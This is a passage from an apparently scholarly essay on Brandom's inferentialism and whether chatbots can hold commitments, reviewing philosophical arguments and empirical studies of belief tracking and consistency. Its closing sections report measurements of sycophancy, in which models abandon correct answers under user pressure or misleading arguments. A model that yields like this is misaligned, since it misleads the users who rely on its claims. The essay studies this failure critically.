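3. Language gives her endless properties to ignore. Fodor invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on. When he switches it on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, and a sensible person takes no notice.
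4. A creature without language can't pick out such properties, so it has no ability to ignore them.
5. So a speaker's ability to ignore what doesn't matter can't be made up of abilities that such creatures have.

*A Defence of AI Functionalism* replies that creatures without language also face the problem of holistic updating. A crow that finds a new cat in the garden has to change where it feeds and perches, but not how it cracks nuts. If it can do this without language, a functionalist can use the same ability to explain how people do it.

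Fridgeons hardly ever come up, and it takes no special ability to ignore something that doesn't come up. If somebody does mention them, the speaker has one odd claim to assess, not an infinite number. These points would answer Brandom if he said that fridgeons create a new problem that crows never face. So the fourth step doesn't support the fifth, and the argument gives little reason to think that a machine couldn't learn what to ignore.

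Brandom's argument also fits language models badly. He contrasts abilities that someone can assemble by following an algorithm with abilities that come from training. A language model gets its abilities from training, but the trained network runs as a long series of simple arithmetical operations. If such a network met every condition on the checklist, it would seem to be a counterexample to the 2008 argument. Brandom might answer that the arithmetic doesn't explain how the network separates relevant from irrelevant information, and that functionalists had promised to explain this. That would be a fair criticism of functionalism, but not a reason to exclude the machine.

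### Joining a practice and founding one

A machine that joins a human practice has to learn to use words properly, but it doesn't have to create the standards for proper use, because they already exist. In English, "open" rules out "closed" whether or not any machine has grasped this, so when a chatbot says that a door is both open and closed at the same time, other speakers can correct it.

A group of machines that founded a practice would have to do that as well. A hundred programs might, for example, share a computer and send one another short codes. One might send "K7" whenever the job queue is almost full, and the others would then send fewer jobs. An engineer may translate "K7" as "The queue is nearly full", but this gives the code only derived content, like that of the sign on the museum's door. For "K7" to be a claim in its own right, the programs would have to treat it as needing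 grounds and as ruling out other codes, and be able to challenge a program that sent it wrongly. Something would also have to settle whether "K7" means that the queue is nearly full or, say, that it is nearly full on weekdays and nearly empty on Sundays. The argument about plus and quus applies fully here, because the programs can't rely on the established meanings of English words to settle this.

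Brandom told Frápolli and Wischin that it makes no difference whether the programs run on one physical machine or several, provided they don't depend on humans. So two chatbots that argue in English aren't founding a practice, even if no person ever reads the conversation, because they learned their words from human writing.

In *Intelligence and Spirit* (Urbanomic), the philosopher Reza Negarestani is optimistic that machines could found a community of their own. Building on Brandom, he argues that manipulating symbols is enough for meaning when the system also interacts with others under the right conditions. Interaction alone is not enough, since heating controllers in neighbouring rooms interact and nobody thinks their signals mean anything to them. Negarestani requires participants to use their expressions in ways they can justify to one another, so the programs would still have to meet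 something like Brandom's checklist before "K7" meant anything.

Brandom called computers "second-class members" because people use them as reporters, and he was explaining why joining the community is the easier task. If a sensor in a museum's basement shows rising water, the staff are entitled to say that the basement is flooding, much as if a colleague had told them. But if somebody doubts the reading, a technician has to defend it by showing when she last calibrated the sensor. The sensor entitles other people to make claims but has no duty to justify what it shows. To be a full member, a machine would have to answer the doubt itself.

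### Whether treatment as a member is enough

People already demand reasons from chatbots and complain when the chatbots contradict themselves. According to Brandom, commitments exist because people adopt normative attitudes, such as holding one another to what they say. That might seem to imply that our complaints are enough to give a chatbot commitments.

It doesn't follow. Brandom, in *Modernity and Language*, distinguishes the claim that attitudes are necessary for a normative status from the stronger claim that they are sufficient. Nobody could be married if people didn't recognise marriages, but a hotel guest who mistakes two strangers for a couple doesn't marry them. Brandom (2019), in *Recollection and Recognition*, a series of lectures whose first draws on his book *A Spirit of Trust*, calls a status "virtual" if it exists only as the object of somebody's attitude. Ana's record shows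 that the chatbot has at least virtual commitments. For these to become actual, one of three things might be needed:

- *Treatment*: other people hold the system to the claim.
- *Acknowledgement*: they hold it to the claim, and the system takes the claim as binding on itself.
- *Mutual recognition*: in addition, the system and at least one other participant each accept the other's authority to make commitments and to hold others to theirs.

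The three answers give different results for a parrot, a three-year-old child, a company and a chatbot:

| Case | Treatment | Acknowledgement | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot that says "The museum is open" | Committed, if its owners treat it so | Not committed | Not committed |
| Child who says "I'll put the cars away" | Committed | Committed, if she grasps that she has to do it or take it back | Committed, if she and her parents can each hold the other to what they say |
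| Company that promises a refund | Committed | Committed, because its staff can acknowledge the promise on its behalf | Committed, because they can also hold customers and suppliers to theirs |
| Chatbot that says "The museum is open" | Committed to users who treat it so | Committed only if it really stands by the claim or withdraws it | Committed only if it also holds users to their claims, and some user accepts this |

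#### Treatment

Brandom illustrates the first answer with the old British custom of taking the Queen's shilling. A man who accepted the coin from a recruiting sergeant had enlisted, whether or not he knew it, simply because his action entitled others to treat him as a soldier. Brandom says he tried to get as far as possible in *Making It Explicit* with this notion of responsibility alone. He chose this approach because it was the boldest hypothesis and the easiest to refute, and he now says that this notion isn't responsibility in the full sense.

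The parrot shows that treating something as a reason-giver is not enough to make it one. If it were, owners who asked their parrot for reasons and held its silence against it would be making no mistake, because their attitude would have given the parrot a commitment. A defender might reply that the owners would soon give up, since the parrot never does anything with their questions, but the parrot would still have been committed until they did. The shilling doesn't help either. It turned a man into a soldier because he could already take orders and keep or break an oath, so a sergeant could not recruit a horse by giving it the coin.

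Whether the chatbot is treated as a member also varies from user to user. One user demands a reason for its claim about the museum, while another reads the same message like a list of search results. If being treated as a member is all that membership requires, neither user can be wrong about whether the chatbot owes anyone a reason.

#### Acknowledgement

Kant held that a rational being is bound by what she acknowledges and by whatever follows from it. On Brandom's reading, she makes herself responsible by taking herself to be responsible. Brandom adds that acknowledging a commitment is different from attributing one to a person who happens to be oneself. Suppose a club member reads in the minutes that the treasurer must file the accounts by Friday. She agrees that the treasurer is obliged to do so, but she has forgotten that she was elected treasurer last week. She has attributed the obligation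 to the right person but hasn't acknowledged it, and she won't file anything until she realises that she is the treasurer.

A chatbot could make the same omission. It might read a transcript, correctly say that the assistant who called the museum open now owes the user a correction, and still go on recommending the visit. Saying "I was wrong" isn't enough, because a parrot could learn to say that too. The acknowledgement has to affect what the system goes on to say and do. A three-year-old can do this in simple cases. When her father reminds her about the toy cars, she may fetch them or say that she's too tired, and even the excuse shows that she takes the reminder to be about something she owes.

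A machine would also have to let others hold it to the commitments it acknowledges. Suppose a user finds the museum's doors locked, and the chatbot tells him that by "open" it meant only that the museum's website was working. If the chatbot has the final say about what it committed itself to, nothing could ever show that it had broken a commitment, so it had none. Brandom finds this point in Hegel's discussion of the Master, who claims authority over others without being responsible to anyone. The Master can't commit himself to anything, because anyone who makes a commitment can be judged by a standard he doesn't control. Brandom therefore thinks that acknowledging a commitment is empty unless one has given someone else the authority to hold one to it.

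#### Mutual recognition

In the 2019 lectures, Brandom follows Hegel in requiring both acknowledgement and attribution. On his account, a commitment is actual if and only if the speaker acknowledges it, someone else attributes it to her, and each recognises the other's authority to do so.

In the museum conversation, the user would have to accept that the chatbot can make claims on its own account, and the chatbot would have to accept that he is entitled to challenge them. It would also have to hold him to what he says. When he objects that today is a public holiday, a full member could ask him how he knows. Many users would think a product that asked this was faulty. Brandom (2015), in *From Subordination, through Autonomy, to Mutual Recognition*, describes selves as beings that can both undertake responsibilities and exercise authority. A chatbot whose developers had trained it to give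 way to every user would have no authority over anyone, even if it answered conscientiously for its own claims.

The company passes this test without being a living thing or having feelings, which supports Brandom's view that neither is required. But it passes because its employees are already members who can make and accept promises on its behalf, so it doesn't show that something could be a member without any members inside it.

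The most troubling feature of mutual recognition is that it makes membership depend on what others are willing to accept. Courts have refused to hear the testimony of slaves, who plainly still had beliefs. Brandom can reply that his account requires recognition from just one other recognised participant, and that people whom the powerful excluded still recognised one another.

This reply doesn't help a machine that nobody recognises. Imagine two identical robots that do and say the same things. One has an owner who argues with it as an equal, and the other has an owner who never takes anything it says as a claim. On Brandom's account, only the first robot can have commitments. This is plausible for promises, since a promise that nobody accepts may not bind anyone. It is much less plausible that only the first robot believes its battery is low, when both have gone to the charger for the same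 reason. An owner's attitude could affect whether the robot owes him an explanation, but it doesn't change why the robot went to the charger.

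## The dispute over whether language models are members

Philosophers who disagree about whether language models are members of our discursive practice mostly agree that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and withdraw claims when users object. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, grants all of this but concludes that they only simulate taking part. He calls their outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but don't commit the system to anything. The dispute is therefore about what else membership requires. Critics have pointed to how the models learned, how they stand in relation to people, and whether they have anything to lose.

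### What training teaches

*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, the article that Sambrotta discusses, argues from the way developers train the models. It uses Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and behaving in a way that happens to fit one. A river may run exactly along a border without obeying the treaty that drew it. As Sambrotta presents the argument, a language model fits the norms of inference in much the same way. It learns which words tend to follow which, so at most it masters norms for sequences of words. The norm that "Today is a public holiday" counts against "The museum is open" is of a different kind, because it concerns what is a reason for what. Anyone who ignores the difference is what Brandom calls a "regularist", someone who thinks that following a rule is just behaving regularly.

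Sambrotta doesn't think the later stages of training help. People do correct a model, in a way, when they rank its responses. But he says that to correct a child is to take her to have committed herself to something and to be answerable for it, which is more than classifying her sentence correctly. He regards it as a difference in kind that adults initiate children into a practice, while developers calibrate a system to reproduce statistical regularities. Others disagree about how much the feedback stage matters. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five standard positions on the question in his title, which differ partly over whether language models, chatbots trained on feedback, or both have a semantics.

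One reply to the argument is that the statistics of word use contain traces of inferential norms, because the people who wrote the text were following those norms. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, gives the example of whales. Writers who call whales mammals also treat them as warm-blooded, so a model that learns to continue their text learns to go from one claim to the other. Some common claims are wrong. For example, many people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but they usually concede when others reply that it's Canberra. A model that also picked up this pattern would have learned something about which claims survive a challenge, not only which are popular.

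The 2022 paper *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* makes a more general reply. It holds that meaning comes from conceptual role, the way a system's internal states relate to one another. If so, researchers would have to examine those states to tell what a model means, or whether it means anything, because they couldn't tell from its training data or objective. Millière and Buckner object to the redescription fallacy for a similar reason.

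Sambrotta could answer that a model that has learned patterns of correction has only learned more patterns. The same is true of a three-year-old if we describe only her habits, which fit many different rules. On Brandom's view, her case is different because she and the people around her treat some uses of words as right and others as wrong. The argument from training therefore depends on whether anything comparable happens when people correct a language model.

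### Correcting a child and correcting a model

Suppose a girl points at a picture of a whale and says "fish". Her father tells her that it's a whale, and that whales breathe air as we do. She objects that it lives in the sea. He says that something can live in the sea and still breathe air. The next week she tells her brother that whales aren't fish.

When developers train a model on feedback, a rater might compare two answers to a question about whales, and the training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. The rater may have chosen it for its accuracy, clarity or politeness, and the ranking doesn't record which. Hattiangadi raised the same difficulty about Emma, whose punishments fitted more than one rule. The girl's father is easier to learn from because he tells her what is wrong with "fish". She can also test his reason by objecting to it, which a model can't do with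 a ranking.

Training a chatbot on rankings can therefore teach it the wrong lesson. Leighton explains that chatbots apologise and correct themselves when a user points out an error because raters preferred such responses. If raters reward the apology without checking whether the user was right, the chatbot will learn to give way politely to anybody, without learning to tell a good objection from a bad one. It will behave like the chatbot that would drop its claim about the museum on hearing that the user's cousin dislikes museums.

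Users also correct chatbots in conversation, which is much closer to what the father does. The user gives a reason, the chatbot can dispute it, and its later answers can take the correction into account. But the model's weights normally stay the same, so, as Leighton points out, it may make the same mistake in the next conversation. The girl got both a reason and a lasting change from a single exchange, whereas a language model's lasting changes come from rankings that don't include reasons.

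This is a real difference, but it isn't enough to exclude language models. Suppose the girl's father had never explained anything and had only frowned at wrong answers until she stopped giving them. If she still grew up able to defend her claims about whales and to withdraw them when they were wrong, nobody would deny her membership because of how she was taught. How someone learned is evidence about what she learned, and the way language models are trained gives us good reason to check what they have learned. Even if practices of correction constitute the norms of language, as Sambrotta says, it doesn't follow that every participant must have learned the norms through those practices. He also allows that future developments may narrow the gap, which would be puzzling if the models' origins settled the matter.

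### Membership as a position

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) gives an argument that doesn't depend on how the models learned. He thinks the debate about what they can do is beside the point, because membership is a position, not an ability. To undertake a commitment, a speaker must belong to a practice in which others can challenge its claims and impose sanctions, and in which it bears the consequences of losing an entitlement. Fenoglio relies on the plus and quus argument, which he takes to show that no fact about an isolated system determines whether it is following a rule. He concludes that no behaviour could show that a system has this position.

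Fenoglio calls conversation between a person and a language model "asymmetric communication" and defines it by three conditions. Only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable for what happens when someone acts on an answer, and the answer has no standing until a person takes it up. In the museum conversation, the user therefore keeps the score for both sides. All three conditions would still hold for a more capable chatbot, but he thinks they would be easier to forget.

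Fenoglio applies the same reasoning to evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. Jack Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and measured the effect on what the models reported about their own states. He found that they had a limited and highly unreliable ability to notice such changes. Fenoglio accepts the finding but replies that a reliable self-report isn't yet a commitment, because a commitment has to be open to challenge within a practice of mutual accountability. He takes a similar view of experiments in which groups of models settled on shared conventions. He considers these conventions stable patterns and argues that whether they count as norms still depends on people.

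This may seem to exclude machines by definition. Leighton complains that philosophers often exclude language models "by definitional fiat", taking a requirement from one theory of meaning and making it a condition for using language at all. Leighton's examples are requirements such as having communicative intentions or a biological function, but one could make the same complaint about Fenoglio.

The complaint isn't quite fair to Fenoglio. For many ordinary positions, no behaviour could show that someone holds them. Being good at accounts doesn't make a woman a club's treasurer, and a test of her skills wouldn't reveal whether she was. Nobody thinks this is a trick to keep her out, because the club can elect her. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a position in the practice, and rules out only that a machine could gain one by its own abilities. So his argument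 excludes today's machines because of how people now treat them, not because of what the word "member" means. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that the conditions for meaning and responsibility are "irreducibly located on the human side", since they would be there only for now if new institutions could move them.

Fenoglio's three conditions also fit people better than he suggests. On Brandom's account, everyone's claims get their standing partly from how others respond. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that he has the date wrong, and he checks a calendar and withdraws his claim. Fenoglio would say that the correction counted only because the user accepted it. But a friend's correction would also have needed his acceptance to count, so his acceptance doesn't explain why the friend has a standing that the chatbot lacks. To explain that, Fenoglio would have to say what the friend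 can do that the chatbot can't, which would make evidence about behaviour relevant again.

Fenoglio's condition about readers has an odd result. Two scheduling programs might negotiate over a meeting room overnight, with one giving a reason for needing it and the other giving up its booking. According to Fenoglio, the exchange has no communicative standing if no person ever reads it or acts on it. If an engineer opens the log two days later, the reason acquires a standing it didn't have when it changed the booking. We don't think of people's claims this way, since someone whose letter gets lost in the post has still committed herself to what she wrote.

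Fenoglio sometimes claims more than an argument about position could establish. He writes that a model trained on feedback hasn't absorbed its raters' reasons because there is "nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". That claim needs evidence from inside the network. He also says that language models have no goals, but his argument, if it works, shows only that they have no commitments. To show that they have no beliefs or desires, he needs the further premise that these states, like debts, require a bearer who answers for them.

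He is right, though, that it must be possible to hold a member to what it says, and it isn't obvious how anyone could do this with a chatbot. A company might stop an unreliable AI agent from making bookings, much as a group might bar an offender from its weekly festival. But a technician who disconnects a faulty sensor isn't punishing it. Perhaps the agent has been sanctioned only if losing the permission matters to it.

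### Having something to lose

The American philosopher John Haugeland (1945–2010) complained in 1979 that computers don't give a damn. He thought that a reader must care about things, including what sort of person she is, to understand even an ordinary story. *Other Minds Problem Revisited at the Age of AI*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, makes a related argument in Brandom's terms. It says that anyone who asserts something takes on responsibilities, and that a language model can't take them on because it has no "social or existential stake" in giving and asking for reasons.

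According to the abstract, a chatbot lacks this stake because it lacks a body. Having a perspective means meeting the world from one particular place, which a body provides, along with pain, resistance and the limits of the senses. Because of these, things can go well or badly for a person, so she can stand behind what she says. The abstract also uses the philosopher Richard Moran's idea that someone who says "I believe the museum is open" is usually making up her mind and standing by the result, rather than reporting something she found by observing her own mind. According to the abstract, nobody is doing this when a chatbot uses the word "I".

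Some of these steps are weak. A chatbot's access to the world is also limited, since it has the conversation and perhaps a web page, but no view of the museum's doors. AI agents meet resistance too, such as when their code fails a test or a website rejects their login. So limits and obstacles don't separate people from machines. Having a stake doesn't seem to require a body that can feel pain either. A company can lose money and customers without feeling anything, and its promises bind it. A defender of the abstract could answer that the company's stakes belong to its owners and employees. On that view, a machine that nobody owned or worked for would have no stakes.

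Being bound by a claim is also different from caring about it. If a bored museum clerk tells a visitor that the museum is open tomorrow and then finds out he was wrong, he owes her a correction, even if he doesn't care whether it opens. He does care about other things, so he isn't a counterexample to Haugeland, but he shows that a speaker can be answerable for a claim without having a stake in it. The critic must therefore say that something that cares about *nothing* can't be bound by any claim, and the abstract gives no separate argument for this.

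If limits, obstacles and losses aren't enough, only the capacity to feel remains. Brandom denies that feeling is required, since he separates sapience from sentience. A critic who rejects this separation needs an argument against it and can't simply point out that chatbots feel nothing. Sambrotta doesn't rest his case on feeling. He thinks language models lack "not merely sentience" but the ability to hold commitments and entitlements.

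The argument from stakes works best for claims about feelings. The abstract's example is "I am in pain", and a system that feels nothing couldn't be entitled to say that. But it doesn't follow that such a system couldn't commit itself to a claim about a museum's opening hours.

### The case for inclusion

Sambrotta notes that some recent authors think sapience can exist without sentience, and cites Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (2026), which takes an inferentialist approach to language models. If this view is right, the argument from stakes fails. But that alone doesn't make language models members, because a system without feelings may also lack concepts, as a satnav does. Anyone who wants to include them must also show that they can do what concept users do.

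Marchettoni (2025) argues that an AI system has a place in the space of reasons if it can play Brandom's game, in which players give reasons and demand them from one another. He argues that the extreme complexity of neural networks is no obstacle. This fits how scorekeeping works, since Ana can ask the chatbot for a reason without understanding its network, just as she can ask Ben for one without knowing what his neurons are doing. Marchettoni thinks this reopens the debate about how transparent algorithms need to be. If a bank's system could defend its decision to refuse a loan, the applicant might have less need to know how it worked. She would still have some need, because its stated reasons might have had nothing to do with the refusal.

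The conditional is plausible, and most of the critics could accept it. They deny that language models are really playing.

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) start from the theory of meaning instead. Researchers have usually explained language models with distributional semantics, according to which a word's meaning depends on the words that usually appear near it. Arai and Tsugawa explore Brandom's inferentialism as an alternative and find that several of its features match the way the models are built and behave. For example, Brandom doesn't begin with links between words and things, which fits models that learn mainly from text. They also point to his view of logical words and to the loose kind of compositionality he defended against Fodor and Lepore.

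Arai and Tsugawa also use Brandom's account of how inference gives meaning to parts of sentences, which includes substitution and anaphora. In substitution, we learn what "the museum" contributes to an inference by replacing it with another phrase, such as "the building opposite the station", and seeing whether the inference is still good. Anaphora is the link between a pronoun and an earlier expression. In "Ana dropped the vase and it broke", the word "it" takes over the role of "the vase". Most language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention. Leighton explains that attention weighs how relevant each part of the text is to the word the model is producing. This gives the model a way to connect the pronoun with the right earlier word.

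The proposal has limits, several of which Arai and Tsugawa concede. Language models lack the evolutionary history of human speakers. They also process long lists of numbers, while Brandom's theory deals with separate propositions, so it isn't clear what in the network would correspond to a single claim. Brandom could reply that people keep score of what a speaker says and does, regardless of what happens inside the speaker. The most important limit is that Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether language models are rational agents or have sapience. They are right to, because a theory can describe a system's outputs well without the system being a member of the community, just as the theory of harmony applies to music from a player piano as well as from a pianist.

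### Contributing without being answerable

Some philosophers take a position between counting language models as members and excluding them. The blog post *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* takes the quoted phrase in its title from Pete Wolfendale. A tennis ball machine's shots land in or out, and the player has to return them, but the machine isn't competing and nobody could accuse it of cheating. Similarly, a chatbot's sentences could be true or false, and could give users reasons to go to the museum or stay at home, without the chatbot being answerable for what it says.

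Leighton develops a view of this kind by distinguishing norm-sensitivity from norm-responsibility. A norm-sensitive system follows the norms of conversation in the sense that it adjusts what it says when it violates them. In one of Leighton's examples, a user asks a chatbot what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Louvre, and explains that he meant Paris, Texas. The chatbot then tells him about a replica of the Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat on it. Leighton counts this as genuine participation in language, because the two have repaired a misunderstanding and can carry on. A norm-responsible speaker also recognises her claims as her own and accepts that they bind her, which Leighton thinks language models entirely fail to do. Their sentences can serve as commitments in a conversation, but the developers, the companies that deploy the models, and the users are responsible for them.

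This view explains how a chatbot's words can be about the world even if the chatbot isn't a member. Leighton compares the words to a map of Pittsburgh. The map doesn't update itself when the city builds a street, but it still represents the city because people are entitled to treat it as answerable to the city. They can challenge the map, would have to correct it if the streets were different, and let what they see on the ground count against it. The same could be true of the words "The museum is open" on a screen, though Leighton acknowledges that on some theories, meaning requires more. It wouldn't follow that the chatbot believed the museum was open, just as a map doesn't believe that a street exists.

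Leighton argues that a chatbot's written reasoning would count towards norm-responsibility only if the chatbot identified the reasoning as its own, treated it as a constraint on what it said later, and took responsibility for any conflict by defending, revising or retracting something. According to Leighton, current models don't do this. A model may reason its way to one answer about a moral dilemma and then to the opposite answer in a new conversation, without any pressure to reconcile them. A memory tool doesn't solve the problem, because a model can retrieve an old claim without standing by it, just as the forgetful treasurer read about her duty without acknowledging it.

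This is the most useful argument against membership because it shows what a model would have to do differently. But the evidence from separate conversations is weaker than Leighton suggests. A woman with severe amnesia might argue for a claim at breakfast and against it at dinner without noticing. She would be unreliable, but at breakfast she could still defend what she said and retract it if someone showed that it was wrong, so forgetting shows only that commitments don't last. There would be stronger evidence against membership if a model ignored a conflict within one conversation, or a conflict with an earlier claim that it had just read and been told was its own.

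Leighton also asks for more than Brandom does, because norm-responsibility, as Leighton defines it, requires awareness of oneself as a participant who can succeed or fail. A three-year-old who fetches her toy cars when her father reminds her of what she said has acknowledged a commitment in practice, but she may not think of herself in that way. If she still counts as norm-responsible, then responsibility depends on whether speakers treat their own claims as binding, which they can do more or less consistently. Leighton, however, insists that sensitivity and responsibility differ in kind.

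It is also unclear whether Leighton thinks the gap could ever close. The argument is officially about current models, and Leighton says they lack "commitment-keeping architecture", which sounds like something engineers could try to build. But Leighton also says that the gap isn't an engineering deficiency and that better training won't overcome it.

| Author or work | Where the decisive condition lies | Verdict on present language models |
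|---|---|---|
| Sambrotta | In responding to inferential norms as norms, which people learn through correction | They only simulate membership, though the gap may narrow |
| Fenoglio | In a position among people who can challenge and sanction a speaker | They don't have the position, and greater ability wouldn't give it to them |
| *Other Minds Problem Revisited at the Age of AI* | In having a stake, which depends on a vulnerable body | They can't commit themselves to anything |
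| Leighton | In owning one's claims as well as adjusting them | They participate in language but aren't responsible speakers |
| Wolfendale | In playing the game as well as being in it | They are in the game but not strictly playing |
| Simonelli | In sapience, which can exist without sentience | A lack of feeling doesn't exclude them |
| Marchettoni | In the ability to give and ask for reasons | They can be included if they have this ability, and their complexity is no obstacle |
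| Arai and Tsugawa | In the inferential roles of expressions | Inferentialism suits them, but whether they have sapience is open |

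## Testing whether a language model keeps and honours commitments

Researchers can test much of what critics say language models can't do. Leighton says, for example, that a model doesn't treat its earlier claims as constraints on later ones, which an experiment can check. Fenoglio thinks no behaviour could show that a model belongs to the community of reason-givers. But most of the other philosophers in the dispute think membership requires certain abilities, so on their view a model that lacks one of them isn't a member.

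### Recording a claim one rejects

Ana can record that Ben believes today is Tuesday while she believes it is Monday. To do this, a scorekeeper needs separate lists of other people's claims and her own.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called KaBLE, short for "Knowledge and Belief Evaluation". In one of its tasks, the user writes "I believe that" followed by a statement, then asks the model whether he believes it. The right answer is always yes, even if the statement is false. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the figure is a myth.

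The journal version of the study, published in November 2025, covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that..."), the newer models were only 1.6% less accurate on false beliefs than on true ones. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that their accuracy on false beliefs was 95% when the belief was someone else's and 62.6% when it was the user's.

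A model that could not represent a false belief would have failed with Mary too, so the failure must have another cause. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, looked for it by giving ten openly available models the same task in 18 wordings. With "I believe", the models were 28 points more accurate on true statements than on false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate on false statements. Doubt is the right attitude to a false statement, so the models seem to have judged whether the user's attitude was correct when he had only asked what it was.

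Nguyen and Salim confirmed this by changing the instructions. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", the models acknowledged 48.3% of false beliefs on average. An instruction not to check the facts raised this to 80.7%, and an instruction to check them lowered it to 37.2%. So the models can mostly do the KaBLE task, but they often answer a different question. In Brandom's terms, they saw that the user wasn't entitled to his claim and wrote as if he weren't committed to it. That is a serious mistake for a scorekeeper, but the question makes it easy to make, because people rarely ask a listener what they have just said they believe unless they want to know whether they are right. Nguyen and Salim tested only single questions, and they didn't test any of the companies' closed models.

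Stronger models do well on harder tests of the same ability. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tested whether models could say what one character thinks about another character's false belief. Models with only pretraining failed at every size up to 32 billion weights. Models with further training began to pass somewhere between 3 and 7 billion weights, and frontier models made no mistakes. The later training that Sambrotta discounts therefore affects at least this ability.

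The forum post *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran part of a 2023 test called FANToM on recent models. Each scenario is a conversation that people join and leave, followed by questions about who knows what. The strictest score counts a scenario only if the model answers every question about it correctly. In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, scored 12.3. GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4, and the graduate students who took the original test scored 87.5. The models did worst when they had to list everyone who knew something. One model assumed that a man knew a story told before he arrived.

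Some of the remaining errors may be the test's fault rather than the model's. In one scenario, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. The model answered that he thinks she does, because he has mistaken her for Elena. Anyone who distinguishes "believes that" from "believes of" should prefer the model's answer. Collin believes *of* the woman in front of him that she has heard about the tradition, though he wouldn't say that Nina has.

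A member also has to challenge claims that a speaker isn't entitled to, and the speaker has to be able to notice the challenge. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond when a user's question contains a factual error. The models' replies averaged 46.7 lines, and the objection took up two or three of them. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. Among Chinese speakers, only a reply that combined agreement with an indirect objection changed beliefs significantly. A researcher who counts phrases of disagreement may therefore credit a model with challenges that its users never noticed.

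### Giving way to reasons and giving way to pressure

A chatbot that always backs down looks reasonable whenever the user is right. Researchers call this tendency to back down sycophancy, and many have measured it by asking a model "Are you sure?" after it answers correctly. This test measures how easily the model gives way, but not whether it responds to reasons.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both. When a model had answered correctly, they suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it had answered wrongly, they gave it a reference note containing evidence for the right answer. In one example, a model that had credited a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky read a note about Max Bruch's concerto and corrected itself. They also tried presenting the content of the note as the user's own opinion. The table gives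 averages over four sets of questions:

| Model | Dropped a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the user offered the same content as his opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models abandoned right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones on good evidence. The drop in the last column is less worrying, because a reference work usually has more authority than a stranger's opinion, and Brandom's scorekeepers also consider where a claim came from.

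Subtracting one column from another would not give a sound measure of sensitivity to reasons, because Ma and colleagues measured yielding on questions the model had got right and correction on questions it had got wrong, and a model may hold the two sets of answers with different confidence. The models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Ma and colleagues trained the models to resist pressure, but this often made them less responsive to evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave way to pressure 32.9 points less often after the training, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often. Training for both goals at once reduced the problem but did not remove it. They also found that many of the same network components drove both giving way to pressure and correcting mistakes, so yielding to a reason and yielding to a person may be partly the same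 process in these models.

Contradicting a model puts pressure on it, even when the contradiction comes with an argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this pressure. They first had models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new session, a model answered a question and, if it was right, read an argument for a wrong option and answered again, without being told it was mistaken. Over 2,052 questions, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and Qwen3.5-35B, the most stable model, abandoned 17.5%. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the figures may not hold for normal use.

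Some of these changes of mind differ from the failures that asking "Are you sure?" reveals. A student who gives up a right answer because of a clever argument has made a mistake, but she has responded to something offered as a reason. The experiment would be more informative if it also included worthless arguments of the same length.

In a variation that bears directly on Leighton's argument, Nikeghbal and colleagues told some models that the opposing argument was their own, from an earlier session. Each of these models then changed its answer more often, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. So models give a claim more weight when they are told it was theirs. This falls short of what Leighton asks for, because a speaker who discovers that she once argued the opposite has a conflict to resolve, and these models often resolved it by adopting the worse argument.

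A model can also be too reluctant to change its answer and too sensitive to criticism of it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They could measure a model's confidence without showing it its earlier answer, which is impossible with a person. Having chosen an answer made the models more confident in it and so less likely to change it. Yet they gave far more weight to advice against their answer than to advice in its favour. Neither tendency follows the rules of probability for combining evidence.

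### Consistency between what a model says and what it accepts

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. Scorekeeping explains the absurdity, since the speaker undertakes a commitment in the first half and disowns it in the second. Reading the same words aloud from a worksheet isn't absurd, because it doesn't commit the reader to them.

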